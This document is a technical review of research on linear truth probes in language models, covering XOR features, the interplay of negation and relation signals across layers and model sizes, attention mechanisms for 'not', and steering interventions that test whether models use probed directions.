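The "Banana" result surprised Sam Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, because a linear probe can detect the word after the averages are subtracted only through its XOR with the answer, which a model has no obvious reason to compute. Rohin Shah, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that the model did represent this XOR linearly. He guessed that language models often compute XORs of their features, though he did not expect it for every pair. In January 2024 Marks ran experiments to prove Shah wrong, but the results supported Shah's view.

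Marks used the statements about cities and their negations, and prefixed half of the original statements, along with their negations, with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:", as in "Alice: The city of Turin is not in Italy." Each statement then had three labels: has_alice, has_not, and label, which is the truth value. Marks recorded the activation over the final full stop at layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B and fitted linear probes for targets that included the XORs of these labels, training on 80% of the statements and testing on the rest.

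| Combined label | True for | Natural meaning |
|---|---|---|
| has_not xor label | true affirmative and false negated statements | the relation holds |
| has_alice xor has_not | Alice's affirmative and Bob's negated statements | none |
| has_alice xor label | Alice's false and Bob's true statements | none |

The probes classified these combinations perfectly or almost perfectly. This is expected for has_not xor label, which is the relation label and has the direction t_P. It is surprising for has_alice xor has_not, because who is speaking has nothing to do with whether a sentence about a city contains "not", and combining the two facts seems useless for predicting text.

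Marks then subtracted each group's average activation from the affirmative and negated statements separately, as CCS does with its pairs. A linear probe could no longer detect has_not, but it could still detect has_alice xor has_not and has_not xor label. The results were similar when the names came at the end of the statement, and when the inputs were random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

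The XOR direction depends on something the model learned in training. Another possibility was that any large network would have such a direction for any two labels, whatever it had learned, because of its thousands of dimensions and many non-linear steps. To test this, Marks shuffled the weights within each part of LLaMA-2-13B, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the overall statistics of its weights. In the shuffled model, linear probes could still read has_alice and has_not, since the same words still produce the same vectors. But the probe for their XOR did not beat 75%, the score a probe gets by computing OR. Some scores on the shuffled model fell well below 50% because the paired statements were split at random.

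It is unclear how general this result is. Another researcher put Alice or Bob in front of Amazon product reviews and probed a different, unreleased model. Probes for the name and for the review's sentiment were over 90% accurate, but probes for their XOR reached at most 75%, no better than predicting OR. In Pythia-70m, a very small open model, someone else found a probe that beat 75% only at the last layer and at one point in training (step 16,000). These were quick, informal checks, but they suggest that the near-perfect scores on the city statements do not carry over to every model and dataset.

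### Why such directions should ruin probes

If models represented the XOR of any two features, linear probes should rarely work on new kinds of data. Suppose a probe is trained to detect a feature a on data where an unrelated feature b never varies. In that data, a and "a xor b" are either the same label or opposites, so the probe cannot distinguish them and learns a mixture of both. When b changes, the relationship between a and the XOR reverses, so the part of the probe that tracks the XOR pushes it toward the wrong answer.

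The same arithmetic makes a truth probe trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. Let α be the direction for a and γ the direction for the XOR, with the two perpendicular. After b changes, the gap between the two classes is proportional to |α|² − |γ|². If the directions are equally long, the probe drops to chance. A probe trained only on statements about geography would then fail on statements about chemistry, and one trained on short sentences would fail on long ones.

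The number of directions would also grow exponentially, because N basic features give 2^N − 1 ways to combine one or more of them by XOR. Thirteen features would give 8,191 combinations, more than the 5,120 dimensions of LLaMA-2-13B's activations. A model can store far more features than it has dimensions, but this relies on few of them being present in any one text. XORs break that condition, because about half of the combinations are true of any text that has at least one of the basic features.

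In practice, probes often generalise, though imperfectly. Marks trained a truth probe on the statements with "Alice:" and found that it worked well on those with "Bob:", even though the model represented the XOR of the name and the truth value. A probe trained on affirmative statements did much worse on negated ones. The formula implies that the model represents the XOR of truth and the name much more weakly than truth, but that the XOR of truth and negation, which is the relation, is not much weaker than truth.

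XOR directions also make successful probes harder to interpret. Suppose a model represents "the review contains 'great'" xor "the verdict is 'negative'". That feature would be a decent predictor of whether the verdict is correct. CCS could therefore score well on a dataset of film reviews by finding this feature rather than a representation of truth. Marks suspects that this partly explains why CCS worked on the small models in the original study.

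### Basic features and derived ones

The most natural reply is that the model represents basic features more strongly than combinations of them. Marks's data support this. The statements varied with has_not along the first principal component of the activations and with has_alice along the third, while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth component onwards. If γ is half as long as α, changing b still leaves 60% of the gap between the classes, so most statements stay on the correct side of the probe's boundary.

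Marks thought this reply needed a reason why derived features should be weaker, and Shah offered two. If XORs arise as by-products, they should get weaker as more features are combined, and three-way XORs might not appear at all. If the model computes XORs because they are useful, most of them will still be less useful than the features they combine, so training will make them weaker than those features.

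The by-product account needs no deliberate calculation. Write a and b for two ±1 labels. The average activations of the four kinds of text, measured from their common centre, always equal

a·α + b·β + a·b·γ

for some vectors α, β and γ. The vector γ is zero only if switching a changes the average activation by exactly the same amount whether b is +1 or −1. This would be a coincidence in a trained network. The parts of a model that move information between tokens have limited capacity, for example, so a component that helps to carry both features may carry a little less of a when b is present. The question is whether the difference is consistent enough, compared with the other variation among the texts, for a probe to use.

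A toy model shows that consistent differences can arise even when a network is not trained to produce them. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network, typically with 1,000 neurons, to compute the AND of every pair of 100 on/off inputs, three of which were on at a time. This made 4,950 outputs. Every neuron gave each input one of two weights, roughly 0.1 or −0.25, in no discernible pattern, and no neurons were dedicated to particular pairs. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups according to the weights they give those inputs, and the groups respond differently to the four combinations of on and off. Different weighted sums of the groups give AND, XOR or any other function of the two inputs, with some error. Freezing the first layer at random values gave similar results.

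Newgas uses a toy model to explain why probes can still work when XORs are readable. Judging by the model's readout weights, a probe for the XOR needs weights about 2.4 times as large as a probe for one of the inputs. The usual fitting methods penalise large weights, so a probe that could use either label will favour the plain input, even when the XOR is perfectly readable. But the toy network has a single layer and sparse, independent inputs, whereas Marks's shuffled LLaMA had no readable XOR. A random network may need many copies of each feature before the XOR becomes readable. In an informal test with ten random layers, this happened only when the input repeated the same features many times.

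Shah also thought that XORs with "not" might be useful in themselves. A model needs to reverse the effect of a sentence that contains "not", and one way to do this with little computation is to combine the presence of "not" with everything else it is tracking. The XOR of "not" with the speaker's name would then be a side effect. Similarly, when a question ends in "Yes" or "No", the truth of the answer is an XOR, so computing one may be useful on CCS prompts. Neither argument explains the XOR of "true" and "banana" after random text. Better explanations seem to be the by-product account or the suggestion that early layers compute many combinations before it is clear which ones later layers will need.

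If basic features are stronger than derived ones, a truth probe is at a disadvantage when statements can be negated. A model has to retrieve which country Paris is in and register the "not" before it can work out whether the sentence is true, so the relation is the basic feature and truth is derived from it. We should then expect t_P to be longer than t_G, as Vicidomini found in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Varying polarity in the training set is a remedy, and the same approach applies to any other feature that might combine with truth.

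### Tests since 2024

Work from 2025 and 2026 tests the general claim about arbitrary XORs only indirectly. Lee and Kondor studied subject–verb agreement in three small Pythia models. A subject and verb agree when both are singular or both are plural, so agreement is the negation of an XOR. They fitted 30 linear probes for grammatical features at each of the two words and used the resulting 60 scores to predict agreement. Adding up the scores gave AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.76, depending on the model, and multiplying two weighted sums of them gave 0.90 to 0.96.

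This result confirms on real activations that a probe must do the multiplication itself when the model has not. It can't show whether models compute arbitrary XORs, because Lee and Kondor paired subjects and verbs from different sentences. The model never processed the two words together, so it could not have represented whether they agreed.

*Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) studied Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, a model that writes out its reasoning, on problems made of nested logical operations. At layer 20, the answer to each step became linearly separable as the model began to write the tokens on which the step depended, then gradually became less so. At any time, only the current answer and the two that fed into it were separable. This pattern would not appear if the model kept every combination of its features prominent.

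However, that study's measure is stricter than probe accuracy, and the two gave different results. The measure captures how clearly the activations fall into separate groups, while a trained probe can also recover much fainter information. The Alice and Bob XORs may be faint in this way, strong enough for a probe trained on them to read but too weak to disturb most other probes.

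## How the two directions change across layers and models

If a model derives the truth of a statement from the relation and the "not", the truth signal t_G should appear in later layers than the relation signal t_P and be weaker in models that handle negation badly. Several groups have compared the two signals across layers or model sizes, and their results mostly fit both predictions.

### From opposite directions to a shared one

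Marks and Tegmark saw the first sign of this in LLaMA-2-13B, which has 40 layers. They plotted the activations for the city statements and their negations at a series of layers, using the two directions in which the activations varied most. True and false statements did not separate in the first layers. They then separated, but in opposite directions for affirmative and negated statements. The two directions of separation were roughly at right angles at layer 12 and pointed the same way in later layers. They suggest that the model first computes something like "close association" and later gives more prominence to an abstract feature that matches truth in both datasets.

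If t_G and t_P are at right angles, the cosine formula gives an angle of 2·arctan(k) between t_A and t_N, where k is the length of t_P divided by the length of t_G. As the relation signal t_P fades, this angle falls from nearly 180° through 90° (at k = 1) towards 0°. So the plots are what we would expect if t_P starts out longer than t_G and ends up shorter. Even if t_P and t_G keep their directions, t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P go from nearly opposite to nearly parallel as the relation signal shrinks and the truth signal t_G grows.

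We cannot tell from the plots whether the truth signal is absent or just faint in the early layers, because they show only the two directions of greatest variation, and a small t_G would not be among them. Marks and Tegmark also did not measure any lengths or angles.

### Where the truth signal overtakes the relation signal

Poulis and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression probe at every layer of four instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, and the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. The first three of their nine tasks are plain city statements, their negations, and conjunctions of two city statements. The next three are counting tasks, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." The last three are sums with one, two or three operations, where the wrong answers are off by at most 10.

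In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, probes trained on affirmative city statements were almost perfect on held-out ones from layer 4 onwards. But from layer 4 to layer 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers ranked the negated statements correctly. Testing only affirmative statements would have given no reason to prefer layer 16 to layer 6.

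Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance lay along each direction. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 of it and t_G for about 0.1. At layer 12 the shares were about 0.33 each, and by layer 16 t_G's share was larger and t_P's was declining. In the two-direction model, the directions are perpendicular and each one's share is proportional to its squared length. On that assumption, t_P was about 1.9 times as long as t_G at layer 7, and the cosine between t_A and t_N was about −0.58. A mass-mean probe with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on affirmative statements should then have an AUROC of 0.05 or less on negated ones, which agrees with the inversion.

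Even the 0.1 for t_G at layer 7 may overstate the truth signal there. A direction that merely averaged unrelated topics would account for a twelfth of the variance, or about 0.08, across the twelve datasets that Bürger and colleagues used (six topics, each with its negations). If Poulis and colleagues used a similar collection, little of their 0.1 can come from a shared truth signal, which supports their view that the model has not yet computed truth at layer 7.

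They conclude that the two-dimensional structure found by Bürger and colleagues reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing and is not a universal property of truth directions. The claim about a transitional stage is well supported for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Whether the structure is universal depends on the meaning of "universal", because the equation a ≈ μ_i + τ·t_G + r·t_P can hold at every layer with different lengths for the two directions, and some t_P remains at layer 16. The layer results do show that the balance between the two directions at layer 12 does not hold throughout the model.

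Researchers often pick the layer where true and false statements are furthest apart relative to the spread within each group, a choice that may also favour the transition. For affirmative statements alone, the squared distance between true and false statements is proportional to |t_G|² + |t_P|², so the relation signal counts as much as the truth signal. The criterion can therefore select a layer where both are strong, even if t_G stands out more clearly a few layers later. Long and colleagues, who trained on both affirmative and negated statements, found that accuracy on conjunctions, disjunctions and open-domain facts in LLaMA-3.1-8B peaked at layer 16, two layers deeper than on simple statements.

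In the later layers the truth direction also covers more than recalled facts. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" and applied it to the city statements, their negations and the conjunctions. At layer 25 its average AUROC on the three was 0.96. Since no AUROC can exceed 1, its AUROC on the negated statements must have been at least 0.88. All the sums were affirmative, so truth and relation coincided in the training data, but the probe still usually scored true negated statements about cities above false ones. We would expect this if t_P is short by layer 25.

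The shared direction did not extend to everything the model can judge. A probe trained on counting over two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. The difficulty began at three cities, where a model can no longer answer just by checking whether both cities belong to the country. Probes trained on one-step sums lost much of their accuracy on two-step sums and more on three-step ones. The probes were linear and read only the last token, so they would have missed a judgment that the model represents elsewhere or in a non-linear form.

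### Asking the model to judge the statement

All the measurements so far come from bare statements, with nothing to prompt the model to evaluate them. Poulis and colleagues repeated their experiments with "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, and read the activation at the end of the prompt. For the city statements, their negations and the conjunctions, the truth directions were almost at right angles to those from bare statements. Different wordings of the question gave very similar directions. At some layers, a probe trained on bare statements did poorly on statements with the question added.

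Control experiments tested which part of the prompt shifted the direction. Replacing the final colon with a full stop changed little. Keeping the question but dropping "Answer:" gave directions close to those from bare statements, so the question alone does not produce the shift. The new direction appears at the token where the model is about to reply. Replacing the question with the nonsense sentence "Green table running bright." while keeping "Answer:" also moved the direction, though less.

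The question moved the direction and also improved transfer between tasks. For probes trained on one-step sums, the average AUROC on the three simplest city tasks rose from 0.96 to 1.0. For probes trained on two-step sums, transfer was weak without the question, but the average AUROC was 0.96 with it. Neither the nonsense sentence nor a neutral instruction to read the sentence produced this gain. In the Gemma models, the question mainly helped transfer from the counting tasks, so its effect varies between model families.

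One plausible explanation is that the question makes the model carry out the combining step more fully. But a probe at "Answer:" could also be picking up the reply the model is about to give, and Poulis and colleagues did not examine the models' answers. The shares of t_P and t_G at layers 7, 12 and 16 are for bare statements, so it is still unknown whether a question moves the crossing to an earlier layer.

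### Larger and smaller models

Marks and Tegmark found in their plots that model size has an effect similar to depth. They compared statements of the form "x is larger than y" with "x is smaller than y" in three LLaMA-2 models. In the 7B model, the statements clustered by superficial features, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for the two predicates. In the 70B model, they separated in the same direction. The algebra for negation applies here too, with "the first number is larger" in place of the relation, so by 70B the truth signal was stronger than the signal for whether the first number is larger.

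*Probing the Geometry of Truth* covered more models and four kinds of probe. It counted an affirmative probe as a success on a topic if the probe's AUROC on the negations exceeded 0.5.

| Model | Layer read | Topics with success (of six) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 12 and 13 | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 13 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 13 | 4, with scientific facts borderline |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 12 and 13 | 4 |
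| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 33 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 33 | 6 |

The trend follows general ability more closely than size, since Llama-3.1-8B did as well as the larger but older Llama-2-13B. For a mass-mean probe, an AUROC above 0.5 means that t_G is longer than t_P on that topic. The table therefore counts the topics on which the truth signal was stronger than the relation signal at one layer, but does not show how much stronger it was.

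The choice of layer probably explains some of the pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the two signals are about equal at layer 12, and in LLaMA-2-13B the city statements and their negations separate at right angles there. Both models were read at layer 12 or 13, close to where the signals cross, so we would expect some topics to fall on each side. For Llama-2-7B, the criterion for choosing a layer gave a clear peak only for the Spanish words, so there was less reason to look for truth at layer 12 in the other topics. The 70B models have 80 layers, and by layer 33 they have had more than twice as many processing steps as the smaller models at the layers used. A larger model might need as many layers as a small one to combine "not" with the fact, and still finish within a smaller fraction of its depth. Comparing the crossing layers of models of different sizes would test this, but the experiment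 used one layer per model.

The last token may not be equally informative in models of every size. When Marks and Tegmark patched activations in LLaMA-2-70B, the full stop carried a summary of the statement for statements about cities but not for those about Spanish words.

From these results, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* argues that capable models do not need a method like TTPD, because their affirmative and general truth directions nearly coincide. The cosine between t_A and t_G is 1/√(1 + k²), which is 0.71 when the two signals are equally long and 0.89 when the relation signal is half as long as the truth signal. The argument is therefore reasonable for a model whose truth signal is much longer than its relation signal, but success on four or five topics out of six does not show that a model meets this condition.

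Vicidomini found a cosine of −0.415 between t_A and t_N at layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, this implies that t_P was about 1.56 times as long as t_G. Since t_G is half of t_A + t_N and t_P is half of t_A − t_N, their dot product is a quarter of |t_A|² − |t_N|², so they are at right angles exactly when t_A and t_N are equally long. If one of t_A and t_N were twice as long as the other, the same cosine would make t_P about 1.41 times as long as t_G. Because the cosine is negative, t_P is longer than t_G whether or not they are at right angles.

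Halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B, the relation signal was still about one and a half times as long as the truth signal, whereas halfway through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the truth signal was longer. Vicidomini chose layer 14 using affirmative facts, which favors layers with a long t_P as much as those with a long t_G. The polarity test also covers only one layer of one model and comes from a single independent researcher, so other groups should repeat it before the ratio is treated as typical of small models. The truth signal may or may not overtake the relation signal later in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Depth alone does not guarantee it, since in Laubrock's experiments the affirmative probe still inverted two thirds of the way through two base models, though not after supervised fine-tuning.

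A similar order may appear during training. Zhou and colleagues tested versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in training on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Accuracy on the negated prompts fell sharply early in training, then rose and levelled off at a little over 50%. The early fall suggests that the model learned which words go together before it learned to let "not" override those associations. However, even early in training, "not" shifted the model's preferences in the right direction.

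### How "not" reaches the end of the sentence

For the truth signal to appear at the full stop, the model has to bring information about both the fact and the "not" to that token. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and all earlier ones, then adds up information from them in proportion to the weights. A feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. The 2026 studies of negation are the closest evidence on how information about "not" moves between tokens, although they examine how models complete sentences or answer questions rather than how they judge statements.

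Zhou and colleagues used 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in a negating word. In Llama-3.1-8B, they first looked at the last token of the phrase being negated, such as "amphibian" in "not an amphibian". They fitted a classifier at each layer to tell negated prompts from affirmative ones, and by layer 4 the classifiers were almost perfect on held-out prompts. The early attention layers had therefore moved information about the "not" to the word it applies to.

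They then used two interventions to find out which layers pass the negation on to the end of the prompt. In path patching, they replaced the attention output at the last token with the output from the affirmative prompt and checked whether the model's preference flipped. In the other, they let the last token attend only to itself and the first token of the prompt, which carries no useful information. Blocking attention this way around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts. Blocking it around layer 17 raised accuracy, because some heads there promote words that go with the phrase being negated, such as "frog" for "not an amphibian". Blocking much later layers made little difference. The results for Mistral-7B were similar.

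Zhou and colleagues converted the attention outputs of layers around 14 into the words they favoured. In more than 80% of the prompts, at least one layer favoured words that fit the negated phrase, such as "America" for "not in Asia". In more than 30%, at least one layer suppressed words that fit the phrase without "not", such as "European" for "not in Europe". These percentages come from a lenient test, because a language model did the labelling and needed only one matching word among ten. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model mainly builds a representation of "not Y" and, to a lesser extent, suppresses Y. Feed-forward layers from about 17 to 25 then turn this into an answer.

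Poulis and colleagues studied the instruction-tuned version of the same model, so the two sets of results can be placed side by side.

| Layer | Finding in Llama-3.1-8B | Study |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | "Not" is readable at the end of the negated phrase | Zhou and colleagues |
| 4–10 | A probe fitted to affirmative city statements inverts on negated ones | Poulis and colleagues |
| 12 | t_P and t_G account for similar shares of the variance | Poulis and colleagues |
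| About 14 | Attention carries the negated phrase to the last token | Zhou and colleagues |
| 16 | t_G accounts for more of the variance than t_P | Poulis and colleagues |
| About 17 | Some heads favour the answer to the affirmative prompt | Zhou and colleagues |

The prompts differ, and the two studies may number the layers differently by one. Even so, the table shows the "not" reaching the negated phrase long before t_G becomes strong. This suggests that the truth signal lags because the model is slow to pass the "not" on or to combine it with the fact.

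Yoon and colleagues traced the same path in Gemma 3-12B-IT, a larger Google model, using questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?". They replaced parts of the attention output in one version of a question with the corresponding parts from the other, one route at a time. Replacing the direct route from "not" to the final token had almost no effect. The main route ran through the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of". The negation reached these words mostly in layers 8 to 11 and moved from them to the final token in layers 22 to 25.

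The negation signal that reaches the final token is much the same whatever the question is about. At layer 22, the change in activation caused by negation had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 with its mean over all the questions. When Yoon and colleagues subtracted this mean change around layer 25, the model went back to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. In the terms used here, the signal is a polarity direction. It marks the question as negated but contains little about the question's subject, such as Madrid, so the model has to do most of the combining of negation and subject afterwards.

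The later components combine the negation with the fact in three ways. Some heads that normally retrieve the original answer attend less to the word that answer depends on. When the model changed its answer under negation, the weight that head 13 in layer 31 gave to words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6%. When the model wrongly repeated its answer, the weight fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. Other heads attend more to the kind of answer required, and a small set of neurons in the feed-forward layers promotes particular candidates, such as "Paris". In the failed cases, doubling the negation's effect on these neurons cut the share of repeated answers from 100% to 58.6%.

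In Zhou and colleagues' account, the model builds a meaning for the negated phrase, whereas in Yoon and colleagues' account, it weakens the original answer and gives an alternative, often the same one whichever answer it has to exclude. The difference may come from the questions, because "not a gas" has a natural complement and "not the capital of Spain" does not. Either account could apply to "Paris is not in France". The model might represent "not in France" and compare Paris with it, or it might retrieve the link between Paris and France and weaken it.

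The second route shows how attention could produce a truth signal from a relation signal. A head's output is a weight multiplied by a vector, and Yoon and colleagues found that negation mainly changes the weights on the words that determine the answer, and not the information that those words carry. Suppose that a head reading a statement copies the relation signal r·v to the full stop, with weight w₊ if the statement is affirmative and w₋ if it is negated. Since r·p = τ, its output is

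½(w₊ + w₋)·r·v + ½(w₊ − w₋)·τ·v.

The second term is a truth signal, which appears even though no component explicitly compares "not" with the fact. With weights of 36.3% and 8.6%, the relation term would be 0.22 and the truth term 0.14. Attention weights cannot be negative, so in this simplified picture the truth term from one such head can never exceed the relation term. The truth signal can be the larger one only if something else cancels part of the relation signal, for example a head that writes in the opposite direction and attends more when the statement is negated. Such cancellation would fit the order in which the two signals grow, but nobody has shown that it happens when a model reads a statement.

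Evidence on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, is less clear. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, switched off individual attention heads and found that a few in layers 4 to 6, including head 11 in layer 5, mattered most for the model's response to negation. Without them, the model became less sensitive to "not" on one set of sentences but more sensitive on a second set, so what these heads do may depend on the wording.

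In fourteen small models, Vicidomini split each layer's update into the part written by attention and the part written by the feed-forward layer, and measured how well each part separated true from false CounterFact statements. At the layer where the truth signal was easiest to read, the attention part separated them better than the feed-forward part in all fourteen models. It also did better than the whole activation, with an AUROC of 0.845 against 0.792 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example. Attention therefore seems to bring the recalled fact to the full stop.

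After that layer, the feed-forward layers tended to write in the opposite direction. When Vicidomini switched them off in the next three layers and refitted the axis, the AUROC rose in each of nine models, by between 0.05 and 0.21. Removing only the part of the feed-forward output that lay along the original axis raised it by an average of 0.014, so simple erasure leaves much of the larger gain unexplained.

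This experiment used only affirmative statements, so its axis is the affirmative direction t_A, which contains both t_G and t_P. The feed-forward layers may be weakening the truth signal, or they may be removing the relation signal after the model has used it. The second explanation would match the decline in t_P that Poulis and colleagues measured by layer 16. Repeating the experiment on negated statements would separate the two explanations. True and false negated statements should become easier to tell apart along t_A if the layers remove the relation signal, and harder if they weaken the truth signal.

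## Whether the model's answers follow truth or the relation

A probe shows that an experimenter can read a label from a model's activations, but not that the model itself uses the label. Later layers may ignore the direction that the probe found, or they may use another direction that agrees with it on the test statements. A model could compute a clean truth signal t_G and still answer by the relation, and it could have a relation signal t_P much longer than t_G that never affects its answers. Testing what a model uses requires changing its activations and checking whether its answers change.

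### Pushing an activation from false to true

Marks and Tegmark reused the prompt format of their patching experiment, this time with statements about Spanish words. Each prompt gave two statements with their verdicts, then a third for the model to judge. They added a vector θ to the residual stream at the third statement's last word and full stop, in the layers they had identified by patching.

The vector θ points along a probe's direction and is scaled so that adding it to the average activation for false statements gives the same probe score as the average activation for true statements. If the model stores truth along that direction, adding θ to a false statement's activation should make the model label the statement TRUE, and subtracting θ from a true statement's activation should make the model label it FALSE.

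Let PD be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over a group of statements. PD⁺ is the value for true statements, PD⁻ is the value for false ones, and an asterisk marks the value after the push. The normalized indirect effect (NIE) is

(PD⁻* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻) for false statements pushed towards true, and

(PD⁺* − PD⁺) / (PD⁻ − PD⁺) for true statements pushed towards false.

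Suppose PD is 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and the push raises PD for the false statements to 0.4. The NIE is then (0.4 − (−0.4)) / (0.6 − (−0.4)) = 0.8. An NIE of 0 means the push changed nothing, and an NIE of 1 means the model called false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally does true ones.

The table gives the results for probes trained on city statements, alone or with their negations. CCS is contrast-consistent search.

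| Training statements | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| cities + neg_cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| cities + neg_cities | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| cities + neg_cities | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

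In the 13B model, the mass-mean direction changed the answers far more than the logistic regression direction. In the 70B model, the methods differed less, and logistic regression was slightly better at turning true statements false. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) repeated the intervention on Llama-2-13B and also found a smaller effect for logistic regression. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that pushes along mass-mean directions almost always switched the model's label, except in a Qwen model.

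Adding the negated cities to the training set strengthened the effect for both methods in both models. The mass-mean direction is 2(t_G + t_P) when computed from affirmative city statements alone and 2t_G when the negations are included, so pushing along the second direction does not change the relation signal. If the model's verdict depended only on that signal, this push should have had little effect, but it moved the 13B model's answers by 0.85 and 0.97.

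This is good evidence that the general direction affects the model's verdict, but it does not rule out that the relation direction does too. Marks and Tegmark fitted these probes at layer 15 of the 13B model, a few layers after the cities and their negations separate at right angles, so t_P may already have been short there. They never pushed along t_P alone. They also tested only affirmative Spanish statements, so their results do not show what either push does to a sentence with "not".

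The number comparisons, however, suggest that a signal other than shared truth could also move the 13B model's verdicts. A mass-mean direction from larger_than had effects of 0.71 and 0.79 on the Spanish statements. Pooling larger_than with smaller_than, which cancels whatever indicates truth in only one of the two sets, cut the effects to 0.26 and 0.53, so the cancelled part must have contributed to the original effects. Marks and Tegmark called this result surprising but did not explain it or the strong effect of a direction fitted to likely and unlikely text.

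A large NIE could also arise because the push simply makes the model favour the answer TRUE. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), pushing a Gemma model along a supposed truth direction made truthful answers more common when the right answer was one of two values and rarer when it was the other. This happened at all nine strengths at which the push had any effect. A bias towards one answer would produce the same pattern, so the result cannot show that the model uses a truth feature. Marks and Tegmark's formula has the same ambiguity, because it gives a higher score to any push that makes TRUE more likely for false statements. This is less of a worry in their experiment because they pushed at the end of the statement, before the cue for a verdict, and took the direction from statements with no verdict attached.

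### Why a good classifier can be a poor lever

Part of the gap between the two methods comes from the rule for the length of θ. Let w be the probe's weights and Δμ the average true activation minus the average false one. The rule requires w·θ = w·Δμ, so θ is the projection of Δμ onto w. For a mass-mean probe, θ is Δμ itself. For any other probe, θ is shorter and covers only cos²φ of the distance from the false average to the true average, where φ is the angle between w and Δμ. At 45°, that is half the distance. If the effect on the answers grew in proportion to this distance, an angle of about 65° would be enough to explain the results for cities in the 13B model (0.13 against 0.77).

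Logistic regression finds a direction at such an angle because it cancels interference from other features. Suppose that truth shifts an activation by (1, 0), and that the length of the city's name shifts it by (1, 1). The first coordinate mixes the two, so the best classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which gives w = (1, −1). This recovers truth exactly. But moving the average false statement, (−1, 0), along w until it scores as high as the average true statement, (1, 0), takes it to (0, −1). In this example, a true statement about a city with an unusually short name would lie there. If later layers cancel the interference as the probe does, they will process the statement as true. If they use only the first coordinate, the push has moved the statement only halfway from false to true.

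Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the difference without relying on Marks and Tegmark's length rule. They built a continuous family of directions,

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class and I is the identity matrix. A very large λ gives the mean difference, and a smaller λ corrects more strongly for the way activations vary within the classes. They adjusted the strength of each push until it disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, so that no direction could win just by pushing harder. The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, and the true and false statements were answers from TruthfulQA.

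Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for classifying was. This held for truthfulness and sentiment in all three models, and in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept they tried. But for sentiment, a direction in between steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference, although this advantage shrank or vanished when they used matched texts for classifying and steering.

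The best linear classifier, Σ⁻¹Δμ, is a filter for detecting the difference between the class means, Δμ. Multiplying the classifier by the total covariance of the activations gives a multiple of Δμ. An experimenter who wants to know which signal a model uses should therefore push activations along mean differences, computed from statements of both polarities so that t_G and t_P can be separated.

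### When the answers disagree with the probe

The other way to study use is to compare what a probe can decode with what the model answers. Laubrock did this with six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters (Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Qwen3 8B, OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B) and their post-trained versions. Each prompt asked whether a statement from Marks and Tegmark's sets was true or false. The statements formed 748 pairs, each with one true and one false statement. Laubrock measured the model's answer as the log-odds of "True" against "False", averaged over both orders of the two options.

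To compare probes and answers, Laubrock used a sensitivity measure from psychology,

d′ = √2 · z(AUROC),

where z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If the scores of the true and false statements are normally distributed with equal spread, d′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. It is 0 at chance and negative if false statements tend to score higher. With 748 pairs it cannot exceed 4.54, which stands for a perfect or nearly perfect ranking. Like the AUROC, it does not depend on the cut-off. This matters here because the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" to almost every negated statement, yet the log-odds still varied from one statement to the next.

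The table gives d′ for the negated city statements. The probes read activations at the end of the prompt, two thirds of the way through the layers. Each pair was in either the training set or the test set.

| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers after supervised fine-tuning | Answers, final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
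| OLMo 3 7B (Think) | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | no checkpoint | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | no checkpoint | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | no checkpoint | 4.54 |

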